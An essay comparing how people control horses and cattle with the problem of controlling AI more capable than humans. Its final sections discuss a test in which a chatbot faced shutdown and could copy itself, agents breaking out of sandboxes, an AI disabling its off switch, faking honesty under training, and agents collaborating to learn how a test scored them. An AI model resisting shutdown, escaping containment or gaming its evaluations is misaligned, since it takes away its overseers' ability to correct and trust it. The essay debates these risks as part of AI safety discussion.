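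The US Bureau of Land Management has placed more than a quarter of a million horses and burros with private owners since 1971, including roughly 6,000 to 9,000 a year in the early 2020s. An adopter normally has to keep the animal for a year before becoming its legal owner. From 2019 the bureau also paid people $1,000 to adopt an untrained animal, until a federal judge ended the scheme in 2025. Some adopters had sent their horses to auctions where slaughter buyers bid, so adoption figures don't show how many horses people trained. Good figures on how many adopters return their horses are hard to find.

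No one seems to have given feral-born and farm-born horses the same training and compared the results. The study of forest-born and stable-born foals recorded how far the foals stayed from people, but not how hard they were to train.

### Zebras and Przewalski's horses

If domestic breeding makes mustangs easier to retrain, zebras, which were never domesticated, should be harder to ride. People have occasionally ridden or driven them. The horse tamer Horace Hayes reported in the 1890s that he had trained a mountain zebra stallion to carry a rider within two days. Walter Rothschild, a British banker and zoologist, drove zebras through London in harness. Colonial governments in Africa were interested in using zebras because zebras resist diseases that kill horses there, but nobody built up a reliable working population.

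Hayes's zebra shows that getting an animal to carry a rider once doesn't require generations of breeding. Getting it to obey reliably for many years, in traffic and among strangers, is much harder. People who tried to use zebras commonly complained that the animals bit, panicked and were difficult to steer. However, breeders have never selected zebras for temperament over many generations, and farmers who could get horses, mules or oxen had little reason to start. The fact that zebras never became farm animals is therefore weak evidence that they can't be domesticated.

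Przewalski's horses, from Central Asia, are closer relatives of domestic horses. Librado and colleagues place them in the same lineage as the ancient horses of Botai, rather than the one that produced modern breeds. A stallion called Vaska reportedly carried a rider at Askania Nova, a reserve in what is now Ukraine, in the early 20th century, but such cases are rare. Few people have seriously tried to ride these horses, because the species nearly died out and zoos have wanted to breed and release them.

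Przewalski's horses may not be a good example of horses that people never domesticated. Anthony and colleagues call them feral descendants of domestic horses from Botai. Librado and colleagues found signs of controlled breeding at Botai, which supports the view that people there domesticated horses rather than just hunting them, though this breeding was never on the scale of the later breeding that produced modern horses.

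### Managing herds that nobody handles

A trainer can gentle one mustang in a few months, but the BLM has to manage tens of thousands. The bureau's *Program Data* estimates that 85,466 wild horses and burros, including 61,523 horses, were on its land on 1 March 2026, up from 73,130 a year earlier. Wild Horse Education's *Review of the 2026 BLM Wild Horse and Burro Population Estimates Report* gives the bureau's upper limit as 25,592, so the estimated population is more than three times the limit.

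Removing animals has not solved the problem. Return to Freedom's *BLM wild horse and burro population estimate climbs; 14,378 to be captured* reports that the BLM removed more than 63,000 animals over five years, yet the 2026 population estimate was within 723 of the estimate at the start of that period. Births had replaced almost all of the animals removed. The BLM was also keeping 57,243 captured animals in corrals and pastures in spring 2026, according to its *Wild Horse and Burro Off-Range Facilities Report*. Nearly 54,000 of these were horses, so the government was holding almost as many horses as it was trying to manage on the range.

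Vaccines can slow breeding. The most common one makes a mare produce antibodies that stop sperm from attaching to her eggs. On Assateague, National Park Service staff have darted mares with vaccine since the 1990s, and the Maryland herd has fallen from about 175 to under 100. The mares live on an island and tolerate people at close range, so staff can find each one again for her next dose. Darting is much harder in herds that run from people on foot.

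The New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service controls feral horses in Kosciuszko National Park mainly by shooting them. It reports that it removed 9,198 horses between November 2021 and December 2025. Staff or contractors shot 6,041 from helicopters, and 1,165, about one in eight, went to new homes. A vet commissioned by the service in 2025 concluded that fertility control could not manage the whole population, because no current treatment reliably makes a mare infertile for long after one dose. The vet thought fertility control might work in small, isolated groups.

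The service wants to reduce the population to 3,000 by mid-2027, according to its *Kosciuszko National Park wild horse management*, and SBS reported that aerial shooting would resume after a pause. A survey published in May 2026 estimated that there were between 6,476 and 16,411 horses, compared with 2,131 to 5,639 a year earlier. Births can't explain most of this apparent rebound. A feral herd rarely grows by more than about 20 percent a year, and at that rate even the highest earlier estimate would have risen to only about 6,800. At least one of the surveys was probably well off, or many horses moved in from outside the park.

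Supporters and opponents of the shooting disagree about whether it is humane. The Invasive Species Council's *Third vet review confirms Kosciuszko horse control humane as court rejects bid* (2026) reports that vets observed no horses that were wounded but not killed. The council campaigns to remove feral horses, but it was describing an independent assessment.

In the Gila Wilderness, federal shooters in a helicopter killed 84 cattle in 2022 and 2023. An estimated 10 to 20 were left in 2024. Source New Mexico reports that a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by ranchers as moot in June 2026, because the Forest Service had nearly finished removing the cattle and now planned to capture any that remained.

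Governments can get rid of a feral herd, as the French authorities did on Amsterdam Island. Keeping a herd alive, free and at a chosen size is much harder, especially when the public objects to killing and too few people adopt the animals.

### What a foal or calf inherits

Mustangs have lived free for up to four centuries, although ranchers kept adding domestic horses to the herds. Trainers can still ride many of them after a few months, so a horse doesn't need tame parents to become a riding horse. It inherits a body that can carry a rider, a tendency to live and move in a group, and the ability to get used to people and learn from the release of pressure. It may also inherit a calmer temperament than its wild ancestors had. The role of temperament is the least certain, because zebras can also habituate and learn, and nobody has compared them with feral horses under the same training.

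Each animal has to learn for itself that people are harmless and what a rope or rein means. A foal or calf on the range grows up beside a mother that runs from people. Henry's experiments with brushed mares suggest that the mother's example matters, and it could make a herd wary within one generation, long before natural selection had much effect. A gentled mustang mare can set her foal a better example, but the foal still has to learn to wear a halter and be led.

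## What the control rests on: intelligence, motivation or shared technology

The table compares the nine cases.

| Case | What the person does | What it depends on in the animal | Equipment and inherited knowledge | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn foals and calves | Holds, touches and halters the young animal | It gets used to people | A halter and a handling routine | The benefit fades; some hand-reared animals lose their wariness |
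| Bit | Presses on the mouth and releases when the horse responds | A sensitive mouth; learning from release | Bit, bridle and good timing | The horse bolts or gets used to a steady pull |
| Nose ring, halter and twitch | Pulls or squeezes part of the head | A sensitive nose and lip; early lessons | Ring, rope, and knowing where to apply them | A bull charges, a horse breaks its rope or fights the twitch |
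| Flight distance | Steps into the flight zone and back out | It keeps its distance from people | A yard, and knowing where to stand | The animal has no room, has a calf to defend or is too tame to move |
| Electric fence and collar | Sets a boundary that gives shocks | It remembers what came before the shock | Energiser or collar, and a training routine | Panic, a strong motive to cross, or a flat battery |
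| Round pen | Chases the horse and stops when it turns inwards | It wants the chase to end | A high fence and good timing | The horse leaves once it is outside the pen |
| Standing still for procedures | Ties the horse up and rewards stillness | It can keep still while under stress | Halter and gradual exposure | Fear builds unnoticed until the horse reacts |
| Avoiding injury | Castrates males, removes dangerous animals and stays behind barriers | Temperament varies, and castration changes it | Gates, escape gaps and veterinary methods | An animal turns on someone who has no barrier |
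| Feral animals | Drives or baits them into a pen, then gentles them | They flee, follow each other and habituate | Corrals and trainers' methods | There are too many to train, and some die during capture |

Most of these methods change what the animal wants to do. The main exceptions are barriers and equipment that holds the animal by force. All nine use something passed down from earlier generations, even if only advice about where to stand. Control usually fails because the animal is frightened, in pain or protecting a calf, or because a gate is missing, and rarely because the animal outwits its handler. Some horses learn to slide bolts and open gates, but their owners can fit a clip that a horse can't work with its lips.

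### What horses and cattle can work out

Horses have a small prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain that McLean and Christensen credit for human planning. In *Whoa, No-Go*, Evans, Cameron-Whytock and Ijichi (2024) tested whether horses can still weigh up consequences. Their 20 horses had learned to touch a card with their noses for food. The trainer then wore a light on her abdomen, and touching the card earned food only when the light was off. For three weekly sessions the horses kept touching the card whether the light was on or off, with a median of 16 mistaken touches in the third session. From the fourth session, each mistake brought a ten-second break in which the horse could earn no food. The median fell immediately to 5.5, and was 7 and 6.5 in the last two sessions.

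Evans and colleagues argue that the horses already understood the rule but had no reason to follow it while mistakes had no consequences. If the horses had still been learning the rule, their mistakes should have fallen gradually rather than suddenly. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and simpler explanations are possible. They counted mistakes per session, so a horse that learned from its first few breaks would also show a sudden drop. In the early sessions, a horse could nudge the card repeatedly, and each nudge counted as a mistake. In the later sessions, the trainer stepped back with the card after the first nudge, which could have reduced the count even if the horse didn't understand the rule.

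Horses are good at reading people. Smith, Proops and colleagues (*Horses give functionally relevant responses to human facial expressions of emotion*, 2016) showed 28 horses photographs of angry and happy faces. The horses' heart rates peaked sooner for angry faces (a median of 14.7 seconds) than for happy ones (29 seconds). Lansade, Colson and colleagues (*Female horses spontaneously identify a photograph of their keeper*, 2020) found that horses could pick out the face of a keeper they had not seen for six months.

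Proops, Smith and two colleagues later reported that horses reacted more negatively to a person with a neutral expression if they had seen a photograph of that person looking angry a few hours before. Amici (2018), in *Memories of emotional expressions in horses*, objects that the experiment used only two people's faces. The researchers also didn't directly compare these reactions with those of horses that met someone other than the person in the photograph.

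Horses may even keep track of what people have seen. Steklis and colleagues describe an experiment in which 19 horses watched someone put food in a bucket while one bystander faced the bucket and another faced away. The horses later touched the bystander who had faced the bucket more often than the one who had faced away. In a Japanese experiment by Ringhofer and Yamamoto, eight horses tried harder to get their keeper's attention when the keeper had not seen where the food was. Neither result proves that horses think about what people know. The horses may have learned that people who face a bucket are more likely to help them get food from it.

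Researchers know less about cattle. *Farm Animal Cognition*, a review of research on livestock, found no studies of reasoning or tool use in cattle, but they do have good memories. *Cognition of dairy cattle* (Proudfoot, Ede and colleagues, 2025) describes cows that remembered a complex maze for six weeks and heifers that remembered trained tasks for up to a year. Cows also kept further away from people who had slapped them on the head. In *Cows visually discriminate and cross-modally recognise familiar and unfamiliar human faces* (2026), Amichaud, Lemarchand and colleagues showed cows silent videos of a caretaker and a stranger side by side. The cows looked longer at the stranger. When the researchers played one of the men's voices, the cows looked longer at the man it belonged to.

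Veronika, a 13-year-old pet cow in Austria, provides surprising evidence of intelligence in cattle. After her owner noticed her scratching herself with sticks, two researchers from Vienna gave her a deck brush, placed at random angles. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Cow Named Veronika Can Scratch Her Back With a Broom* reports that they ran 70 trials. Veronika picked up the brush with her tongue and held it in her teeth. According to Scientific American's *A tool-using cow is challenging what we know about farm animal intelligence*, she used the bristles on the thick skin of her back and the smooth handle on her udder and belly. Researchers have consistently documented this use of one tool for several purposes in only one other nonhuman animal, the chimpanzee.

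In Science Media Centre Spain's *It is demonstrated for the first time that a cow can use* (2026), the animal behaviour researcher Christian Nawroth notes that one animal can show what cattle can do but not how common the ability is. Veronika has also lived much longer than most cattle and has had plenty of objects to play with, including sticks and rakes from her owner. Nothing in the reports suggests that her skill made her harder to manage.

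### Which mental gap matters

People are far more intelligent than horses and cattle, but not every part of that advantage helps a handler. People probably don't gain most from reading the animal's behaviour. The horse Clever Hans responded to movements that people didn't know they were making, while riders often misjudge how hard they are pulling on the reins. A horse can also learn what a person is likely to do in the next few seconds, for example that a farrier will step back if the horse swings its foot.

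A horse that stays tied to a loop of string may lack evidence that it could escape, like the Finnish calves that stayed behind an unpowered fence wire, even though it seems to be failing to reason. A person might accept some discomfort to test whether the rope would hold. Cattle sometimes touch electric fences, but they may be reaching for grass rather than testing the wire.

Foresight seems to matter most. Farmers castrate a bull calf long before he is dangerous, halter a foal while they can still hold it, and build a fence before the animal wants to leave. The animal could prevent this only by resisting before it had any reason to. Even if Evans's interpretation is right, her horses only had to take account of a ten-second delay, while a farmer plans years ahead. But the farmer doesn't have to work out the plan alone, since most people who castrate calves and halter foals do so because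 earlier farmers found that it helped.

### Cleverer animals don't usually rule stronger ones

Greater intelligence isn't enough for one species to control a stronger one. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay, notes that chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards without dominating them, and that the cats sometimes kill them. Its author calls it "underinformed musings", but the observation is sound. Intelligence isn't always necessary for managing another species either. Some ants guard aphids, move them between plants and feed on their sugary waste.

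Human history also suggests that intelligence isn't enough. People hunted horses for far longer than they have kept them. They were painting horses on cave walls more than 30,000 years ago, when they were probably about as intelligent as people today, but they domesticated them only in the last 6,000 years or so. Intelligent people can therefore live near horses for thousands of years without learning to control them. The delay doesn't prove that they couldn't have done it, since they may have had little reason to keep horses.

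Comparisons with other animals give the intelligence explanation little support. People in Asia have worked elephants for thousands of years, although elephants are larger than horses and probably more intelligent. Elephants also kill many of their handlers, and their intelligence may make them more dangerous, but their size does too. Zebras have been hard to put to work, but the people who tried complained of biting and panic rather than cunning.

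### An animal that doesn't mind

A horse that didn't mind pain, fear, hunger or being alone would have no reason to respond to a bit or an electric fence. It wouldn't move away from someone who entered its flight zone, and it wouldn't follow a bucket of feed or another horse. A twitch probably wouldn't work either, because although it acts partly through the horse's own opioids, the squeeze probably has to be unpleasant to trigger them. A trained horse might keep obeying from habit for a while, as the Finnish calves did, but probably not indefinitely.

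A squeeze chute, a sedative or a rifle would still stop such a horse, but none of them can make an animal carry a rider or pull a plough. Even the squeeze chute relies on the animal walking in. People therefore depend on the animal's motivation for nearly everything they keep horses and cattle to do.

Animals always want something, but a bolting horse or a cow defending her calf may, for a minute or two, be almost indifferent to anything the handler can offer or threaten. The handler then loses control abruptly, as the motivation explanation predicts.

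But motivation alone can't explain why people control horses rather than the other way round. Horses also change what people do. For example, a horse that threatens its owner at feeding time can make the owner put down the feed and leave. By the rules of learning, each has trained the other. Yet the owner decides when the horse eats, which horses it lives with, whether it breeds and whether to sell it. People have this power because they have stored feed, gates and halters, and know how to use them.

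### Methods people inherit

Joseph Henrich, a biologist at Harvard, argues that people dominate other species more because groups learn from each other over generations than because of innate intelligence. He calls these groups "collective brains" in *The Secret of Our Success* (Henrich, 2015). He told Harvard Magazine that people can be physically weak because the tools and machines they inherit make up for it.

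*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) supports this with cases in which intelligent people lacked local knowledge. In 1846 the British explorer John Franklin's ships became trapped in the ice near King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. His men had three years' food and a large library, but all of them died in a place where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for centuries. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and manage dog sleds, and survived. The comparison is a little unfair to Franklin, because his expedition had 129 men to feed and Amundsen's had seven.

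The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test because they were already used to life in the Arctic. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members. For about 40 years the survivors had no kayaks or bows. They remembered both but could not work out how to make them. They started using them again as soon as Inuit from Baffin Island, who knew how to make them, arrived in about 1862.

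Horse training has a long written record of this kind of inheritance. In about 1400 BCE Kikkuli, a trainer from the kingdom of Mitanni in northern Syria and Mesopotamia, set out a programme for the chariot horses of the Hittites, in what is now Turkey. It survives on clay tablets, which give daily instructions for about seven months of exercise, feeding, watering and rest. The text is in Hittite, Kikkuli probably spoke Hurrian, and some of the technical terms come from an early relative of Sanskrit, so parts of the method had probably passed between several peoples before anyone wrote it down. But the programme mainly covers fitness, so it is weaker evidence about how people learned to make horses obey.

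In *On Horsemanship*, Xenophon, an Athenian soldier of the fourth century BCE, explains how to make a horse obey. He credits an earlier writer, Simon, and offers to add what Simon left out. He advises owners to have a groom handle a colt so that it associates solitude with hunger, thirst and flies, and people with food, water and relief. He warns against approaching a horse in anger, and tells riders to reward it with relief when it does what they want. Readers could use this advice more than 2,000 years before psychologists defined negative reinforcement.

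People can inherit useful methods without knowing why they work. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* cites experiments in which solutions improved as people copied each other selectively, even though they didn't understand the causes. Many trainers who believe in the lead mare do get horses to follow them. People also inherit mistakes this way, since a wrong theory can survive as long as the method seems to work. Xenophon recommended that riders own a bit with spikes.

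The technology explanation also predicts that control should improve over time, and stirrups fit this well. A stirrup is only a loop for the foot and makes staying on much easier, but riders in China were apparently the first to use them in pairs, in about the fourth century CE, when people had already been riding widely for well over 1,000 years. Basic training has changed less, and much of Xenophon's advice would still suit a young horse today. Nobody has records of how often ancient horses disobeyed, so the improvement in control can't be measured.

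### A child with an ox and a novice with a stallion

Children in New England train and show teams of working steers through 4-H, an American youth organisation. A grown ox can weigh more than 20 times as much as the child leading it. The child doesn't need exceptional intelligence, because someone has castrated the ox and taught the child the commands and where to stand. Often an adult has also chosen a calm calf and supervised its training. The child's control still depends on the ox being willing. If the ox is frightened, a child is in at least as much danger as an adult.

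Suppose a brilliant adult who has never handled a horse is alone in a field with an untrained stallion. The stallion can keep away. If the adult corners it, it may kick or strike, and a novice, however clever, won't know which movement will provoke it. With months to experiment, a fence and a supply of hay, the adult might rediscover approach and retreat, and perhaps the value of releasing pressure at the right time. But each mistake could cause an injury or teach the stallion something unhelpful.

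Both the person and the animal differ in this comparison. If the adult and the child swapped animals, the adult could probably lead the ox after a short lesson, while the child would be in serious danger with the stallion. The animal's training therefore seems to matter more than the handler's intelligence. No one appears to have tested such a swap. The nearest evidence is the study of round-pen videos, in which the amateurs' horses showed about twice as many signs of conflict as the professionals' horses. Both groups had pens, and there is no reason to think the professionals were cleverer, so experience is a more likely explanation.

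### How the three explanations fit together

A handler controls a horse directly by shaping its motivation, and uses shared technology to do so. This technology includes ropes, fences, the rule of releasing pressure when the horse responds, and to some extent the horse itself, because earlier breeders chose its ancestors. People needed intelligence to develop the technology, since they had to notice what worked, copy it and sometimes improve it.

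Experiments on people suggest that invention needs both intelligence and a group to learn from. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports a computer-based experiment in which reasoning helped people to innovate, but groups produced more complex virtual objects than any isolated person could in the same time. *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* (Miu and Morgan, 2020) describes simulated populations of learners. On hard tasks, the best results came from highly intelligent learners who rarely invented anything and mostly recombined what others already knew. Horse training may work similarly, since most good trainers combine inherited techniques and only occasionally devise a new one.

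The best objection to this order is that it understates the role of intelligence. Boyd and colleagues describe the rival view of John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, who argue that people succeed because they can reason about cause and effect and improvise solutions to new problems. Learning from others then makes those solutions easier to acquire. On this view, the bridle and the rest of the handler's equipment are products of past intelligence. Trainers also have to keep thinking, because no manual describes the particular horse they are training. Other animals may lack cumulative technology because they lack the intelligence to build it, so it could be a mistake to treat intelligence and shared technology as separate explanations.

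The peoples of the North American Plains seem to support this objection only in part. They had no horses until Spanish colonists brought them, yet within a few generations many were outstanding riders who had developed their own equipment and techniques. However, some had learned from people who worked on Spanish ranches, and the first horses they acquired were often already tame. Their history shows how quickly intelligent people can adopt and improve a technology, but not that they could have created it from nothing in the same time.

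Human intelligence, including an unusual ability to learn from others, has to come first in explaining why people keep horses and chimpanzees don't, so the objection is convincing on that question. It explains much less well why one person can control a particular horse while another can't. Almost every adult is clever enough to learn to lead a horse, so differences in training, equipment and the horse's own history are likely to matter more. The slow arrival of stirrups also suggests that intelligent people may go generations without thinking of even a simple device that would help them.

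### What horses and cattle can't pass on

Horses and cattle also learn about people, but little of what they learn accumulates over generations. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* notes that many species have traditions. Traditions become cumulative culture only if later generations add to earlier discoveries, and there is no good evidence that this happens in horses or cattle.

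A calf or foal can pick up wariness or calmness from its mother, and a herd may follow one animal through a gap in a fence. It is less clear whether horses and cattle learn techniques by watching each other. In *Dairy cows did not rely on social learning mechanisms*, cows that had watched another cow walk round an obstacle did no better than cows that hadn't. All but three solved it at the first attempt, so the task may have been too easy to reveal any benefit. The paper cites a similar result in horses. Proudfoot and colleagues know of only one direct test of social learning in cattle, so cattle may learn more from each other than researchers have found.

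Even so, a horse that has discovered how to break its rope cannot explain this to other horses. Its owner can warn a buyer, ask other owners what worked or get a stronger rope. Farmers also send many animals that threaten people to slaughter, which removes whatever those animals had learned about resisting. Each foal still has to learn about halters from the beginning, as foals did in Xenophon's time, but its handler can use what trainers have learned since then.

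## What this implies for controlling AI more capable than people

People's success with horses and cattle suggests a hopeful argument about AI:

1. Horses and cattle are stronger than people, yet people control them.
2. So a weaker party can control a stronger one.
3. Future AI systems will be stronger than people.
4. So people can control those systems.

The argument fails because "stronger" means different things for livestock and AI. A horse is physically stronger than its handler, while the AI would be better at planning, inventing and building on what others know, which are the abilities people used to develop halters and fences. Evidence from animals with less foresight than their handlers can't show what happens when the handler has less foresight.

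Handlers control a horse mainly by shaping what it wants, using inherited tools and knowledge, and rarely by outthinking it on the spot. If people could shape an AI's motivation as reliably, they might still control it even if it were cleverer than they are. Much of the disagreement about controlling such an AI is over whether people can shape its motivation that reliably.

### Gorillas, tigers and babies

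Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than themselves. He calls this "the gorilla problem", because the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what people allow.

In Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, the futurist David Wood says people hold off stronger animals, such as elephants and tigers, by using spears, tranquilliser guns, enclosures and other technology, by acting in groups, and by outwitting them. None of these methods would clearly favour people over a more capable AI, which could use and improve technology, run as many copies of itself as the available computers allowed, and plan better than its opponents. Wood's list also leaves out motivation. An enclosure can keep a tiger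 away from people, but it can't make an ox pull a plough, and people want AI systems to work for them.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks a baby controlling its mother is the only example of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts" instead of trying to dominate it.

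The baby in Hinton's example does train its mother a little. Crying is unpleasant and stops when she does what the baby needs, which is negative reinforcement. But this works mainly because she already cares about the baby, and someone who didn't care could leave the room. The mother also still decides where they live and what the baby eats. The example shows that the weaker party can do well if the stronger one cares about it. That is a good reason to want an AI that cares about people, but developers would still need a way to make one.

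### Whether intelligence brings a wish for control

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks the fear of takeover confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not create this drive any more than horns do. They also argued that AI systems did not evolve a survival instinct as animals did, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. LeCun and Zador note that female Asian elephants are clever but have no clear dominance hierarchies, and suggest that testosterone has more to do with seeking dominance than intelligence does. LeCun has also pointed out that politicians and business leaders often direct staff who are cleverer than they are. This is a counterexample to Hinton's claim, though the difference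 in ability is small and the staff depend on their salaries.

Cattle offer some support for LeCun's view that the desire to dominate doesn't come from intelligence, since bulls are much more dangerous than cows or steers and nothing suggests that they are cleverer. But animals can kill people without wanting dominance. A bolting horse wants to get away, and a cow that tramples a walker may only want to protect her calf. An AI could likewise resist people just because they were in the way of its task. Wood lists several things that help with almost any goal, including more resources, not being switched off and not having one's objectives changed. Researchers call the tendency to pursue such things, whatever the final goal, instrumental convergence. Hinton expects any smart AI to quickly develop two of these subgoals, staying alive and getting more control.

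The evidence that AI systems want to survive is easy to overstate. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a test from which Hinton concluded that AI systems "want to survive like we do". The researchers had told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then gave it a company email with the news that it would be shut down because the company had abandoned that goal, along with details of how it might copy itself to another server. With so much prompting, the test is poor evidence of a survival instinct. It fits instrumental convergence better, since a system told to pursue a goal at all costs has a reason to avoid shutdown whether or not it values its own survival.

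LeCun has not changed his mind. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports his view that AI agents involved in recent security incidents did exactly what people had asked, and that the sandboxes meant to isolate them were "leaky and horribly designed". He may be right about the sandboxes, but the theory of instrumental convergence predicts that an agent can break out of one while doing its assigned task, even if it has no desire for power.

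According to Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean outlet iNews24, LeCun also told an audience in Seoul that AI will improve gradually, so no overwhelming system will suddenly appear. Gradual progress would let people learn from their failures, as horse trainers did. But trainers had thousands of years to learn, and horses weren't becoming more intelligent during that time.

### Breeding a tame AI

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that people are domesticating AI. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) summarises a paper he wrote with Simon Friederich in reply to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armies is a form of natural selection that will favour selfish and deceptive AI. Boudry answers that selection tends to produce selfishness only when it is blind. Dog breeders chose friendly dogs and got rid of those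 that attacked people. In the same way, companies retrain chatbots that behave badly, and people still decide which systems to develop and release.

Boudry agrees that AI could become dangerous if it went feral, with systems competing and reproducing without people choosing which ones reproduce. He also concedes that thousands of years of breeding have not removed cattle's urge to survive, and that they still kick when distressed. He thinks AI developers can do better because their systems never had a wild ancestor.

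Boudry quotes a passage from Darwin that shows the weak point of the comparison: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder keeps the calf that looks calm, much as a company keeps the model that behaves well in tests. But horses that stood quietly while being clipped had rising cortisol, so judging by behaviour alone can mislead.

### Changing an AI from the inside

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that AI developers don't have to work from the outside. Their essay *AI is easy to control* puts the risk that AI will cause human extinction at about 1 percent. Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) quotes its main arguments and disputes several of them. Parents, like horse trainers, can only reward and punish behaviour and hope that the brain changes in the right way. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network.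 They usually do this by gradient descent, which in its simplest form adjusts each number, or weight, by the rule:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here w is the weight, L measures how bad the network's output was, and η sets the size of the step. ∂L/∂w is how fast L rises as w increases, so the rule moves the weight in the direction that reduces L. A computer can do this for billions of weights at once. A rider with the same power could adjust whatever in the horse's brain made it ignore pressure from the rider's leg, instead of pressing and waiting for the horse to find the right response.

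Pope and Belrose add that developers can repeat an experiment as often as they like and reset the AI's memory each time. Researchers can't do this with horses, which remember earlier sessions and may react differently the next time.

*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that having a network's weights is very different from understanding what goes on inside it. Pope replies that the argument is about how well the method controls a system, and that the method works even if its user has no idea how the system functions. Horse training supports him on this point, since it worked long before anyone had a theory of learning.

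Gradient descent trains a network to do better on whatever its loss function measures, and somebody has to choose that function. If people score an AI on whether its answers look honest, an honest system and one that is good at faking honesty will both score well. Pope and Belrose expect training to remove a secret plot, because the network could use the same circuitry to perform better. That is plausible if plotting doesn't improve the score, but much less plausible if it does.

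Byrnes finds many of these arguments plausible for systems trained like today's large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. But he expects the most powerful future systems to work more like brains and to keep learning as they think, so an experiment on one could be out of date as soon as it had read that day's news. He adds that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose replies that the argument doesn't depend on language models and applies as long as developers use methods that work on the network's internals, rather than "carrot-and-stick incentives". Horse trainers have little besides such incentives, so Belrose's optimism depends on developers being able to shape an AI in ways that trainers can't shape a horse.

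Byrnes has another objection, which holds even if Belrose is right. A safe method protects people only if developers use it, and some will build an AI that badly wants something, such as money or victory in a war, because they want it too. Farmers make similar choices on a smaller scale, as David Ewan did when he kept his flighty cow.

LeCun also wants to build in the right motives. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports LeCun's proposal for systems that can act only to achieve set goals within fixed guardrails. The guardrails would include obedience to humans, empathy and simple rules such as not running people over. LeCun compares them to animal instincts. He and Hinton therefore agree that safety depends on the AI's motives, but LeCun is far more confident that engineers can specify them.

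### Asking for no more than good behaviour

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, thinks people should stop hoping for complete control. In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), he proposes that an AI's behaviour should be acceptable almost always, to almost everyone it affects, which is roughly what people expect of well-behaved people and trained animals. He argues that nothing better is possible, because a useful agent needs autonomy, imagination and lifelong learning, and the same abilities would let it deceive and disobey. Continued learning could also weaken its early training, much as the benefits of handling newborn foals faded within a year.

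Part of this argument is circular because Minai defines general intelligence as the ability to exploit an environment on one's own behalf. A system that only served people therefore wouldn't count as generally intelligent. LeCun and Boudry would reject that definition.

His standard suits cattle because a cow that gets out of control usually hurts only one person. Many copies of one AI could share a fault and all encounter its trigger on the same day, so behaviour that is almost always acceptable could still end in disaster. Even farmers use barriers and remove dangerous animals rather than rely on good behaviour alone.

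### What a rider leaves to the horse

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, asks in her essay *Total Horse Takeover* what it would mean to control a horse completely. If a rider could command every muscle, the horse would fall over, because the rider wouldn't know where each hoof was pressing and couldn't work out the right movements in time. Extra control helps only someone who knows how to use it. The rider does better by leaving balance, breathing and footing to the horse.

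The rider can't leave everything to the horse, though. A horse doesn't know what London is, so the rider has to choose the route and ask for each turn. The rider also steps in on details, such as keeping to one side when another horse passes.

Grace suggests that a rider usefully controls a horse by changing one part of what it is already doing, and the horse adjusts the rest to fit. If the rider turns the horse left, it finds new places to put its feet. The rider's power therefore depends on what the horse can adjust to. If someone lifts a horse's foot high in the air, for example, the horse puts it down again.

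A horse asked to speed up must also counteract the effects the rider doesn't want and keep the ones the rider does. Going faster uses up oxygen and covers more ground. The rider wants the horse to replace the oxygen but still cover the extra ground. A horse gets this right because of how its body works. An AI with many more ways to respond would have to know what the request was for to tell which effects to counteract.

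On this view, the total amount of control can grow, so one side can gain control without the other losing any. A horse that learns a new skill and uses it when asked gives its rider more control, and a very capable AI could do the same for people. But if the horse used each new skill only for itself, the rider's share of control would shrink, even though the rider had as much control as before.

The rider's share also depends on being able to judge the result. A rider who knows the way to London can see when the horse takes the wrong road. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that current agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Checking every step of such work could take nearly as long as doing it. If AI also became better at choosing goals and how to reach them, people might still be able to intervene but have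 little idea when they should.

Jarrahi and Ahalt (2024) are more optimistic in *What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach Us About Effective Human-AI Interactions*. They compare human oversight of AI to a rein, and want people to keep the final responsibility while giving the AI some freedom, as good riders do with horses. AI would process large amounts of data and people would provide the strategy. This is sensible advice while people are the better strategists, but an AI that was better at strategy would remove the reason for dividing the work this way.

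### Which conditions still hold

People can control horses and cattle partly because the animals have stable fears, don't know their handlers' plans, can't pool what they learn, and are individually replaceable. AI systems in late 2026 meet these conditions to very different degrees.

Nearly all horses dislike pressure on their gums and being left alone, so a method of control that works on one horse will probably work on its descendants. AI systems have no such inherited dislikes. Developers can change a model's tendencies much faster than breeders can change a horse's, but each new model may respond differently to the same method, so developers have to test the method again. Threatening to shut an AI down would be less effective than using a bit on a horse, because the threat would work only if the AI minded being shut down, and then it would have a reason to disable its off switch.

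A steer doesn't know that the farmer plans to sell it in the autumn, but AI models learn from human writing, including a great deal about how people test and restrain AI. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI agents had worked together and tried to learn how a test was scoring them (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

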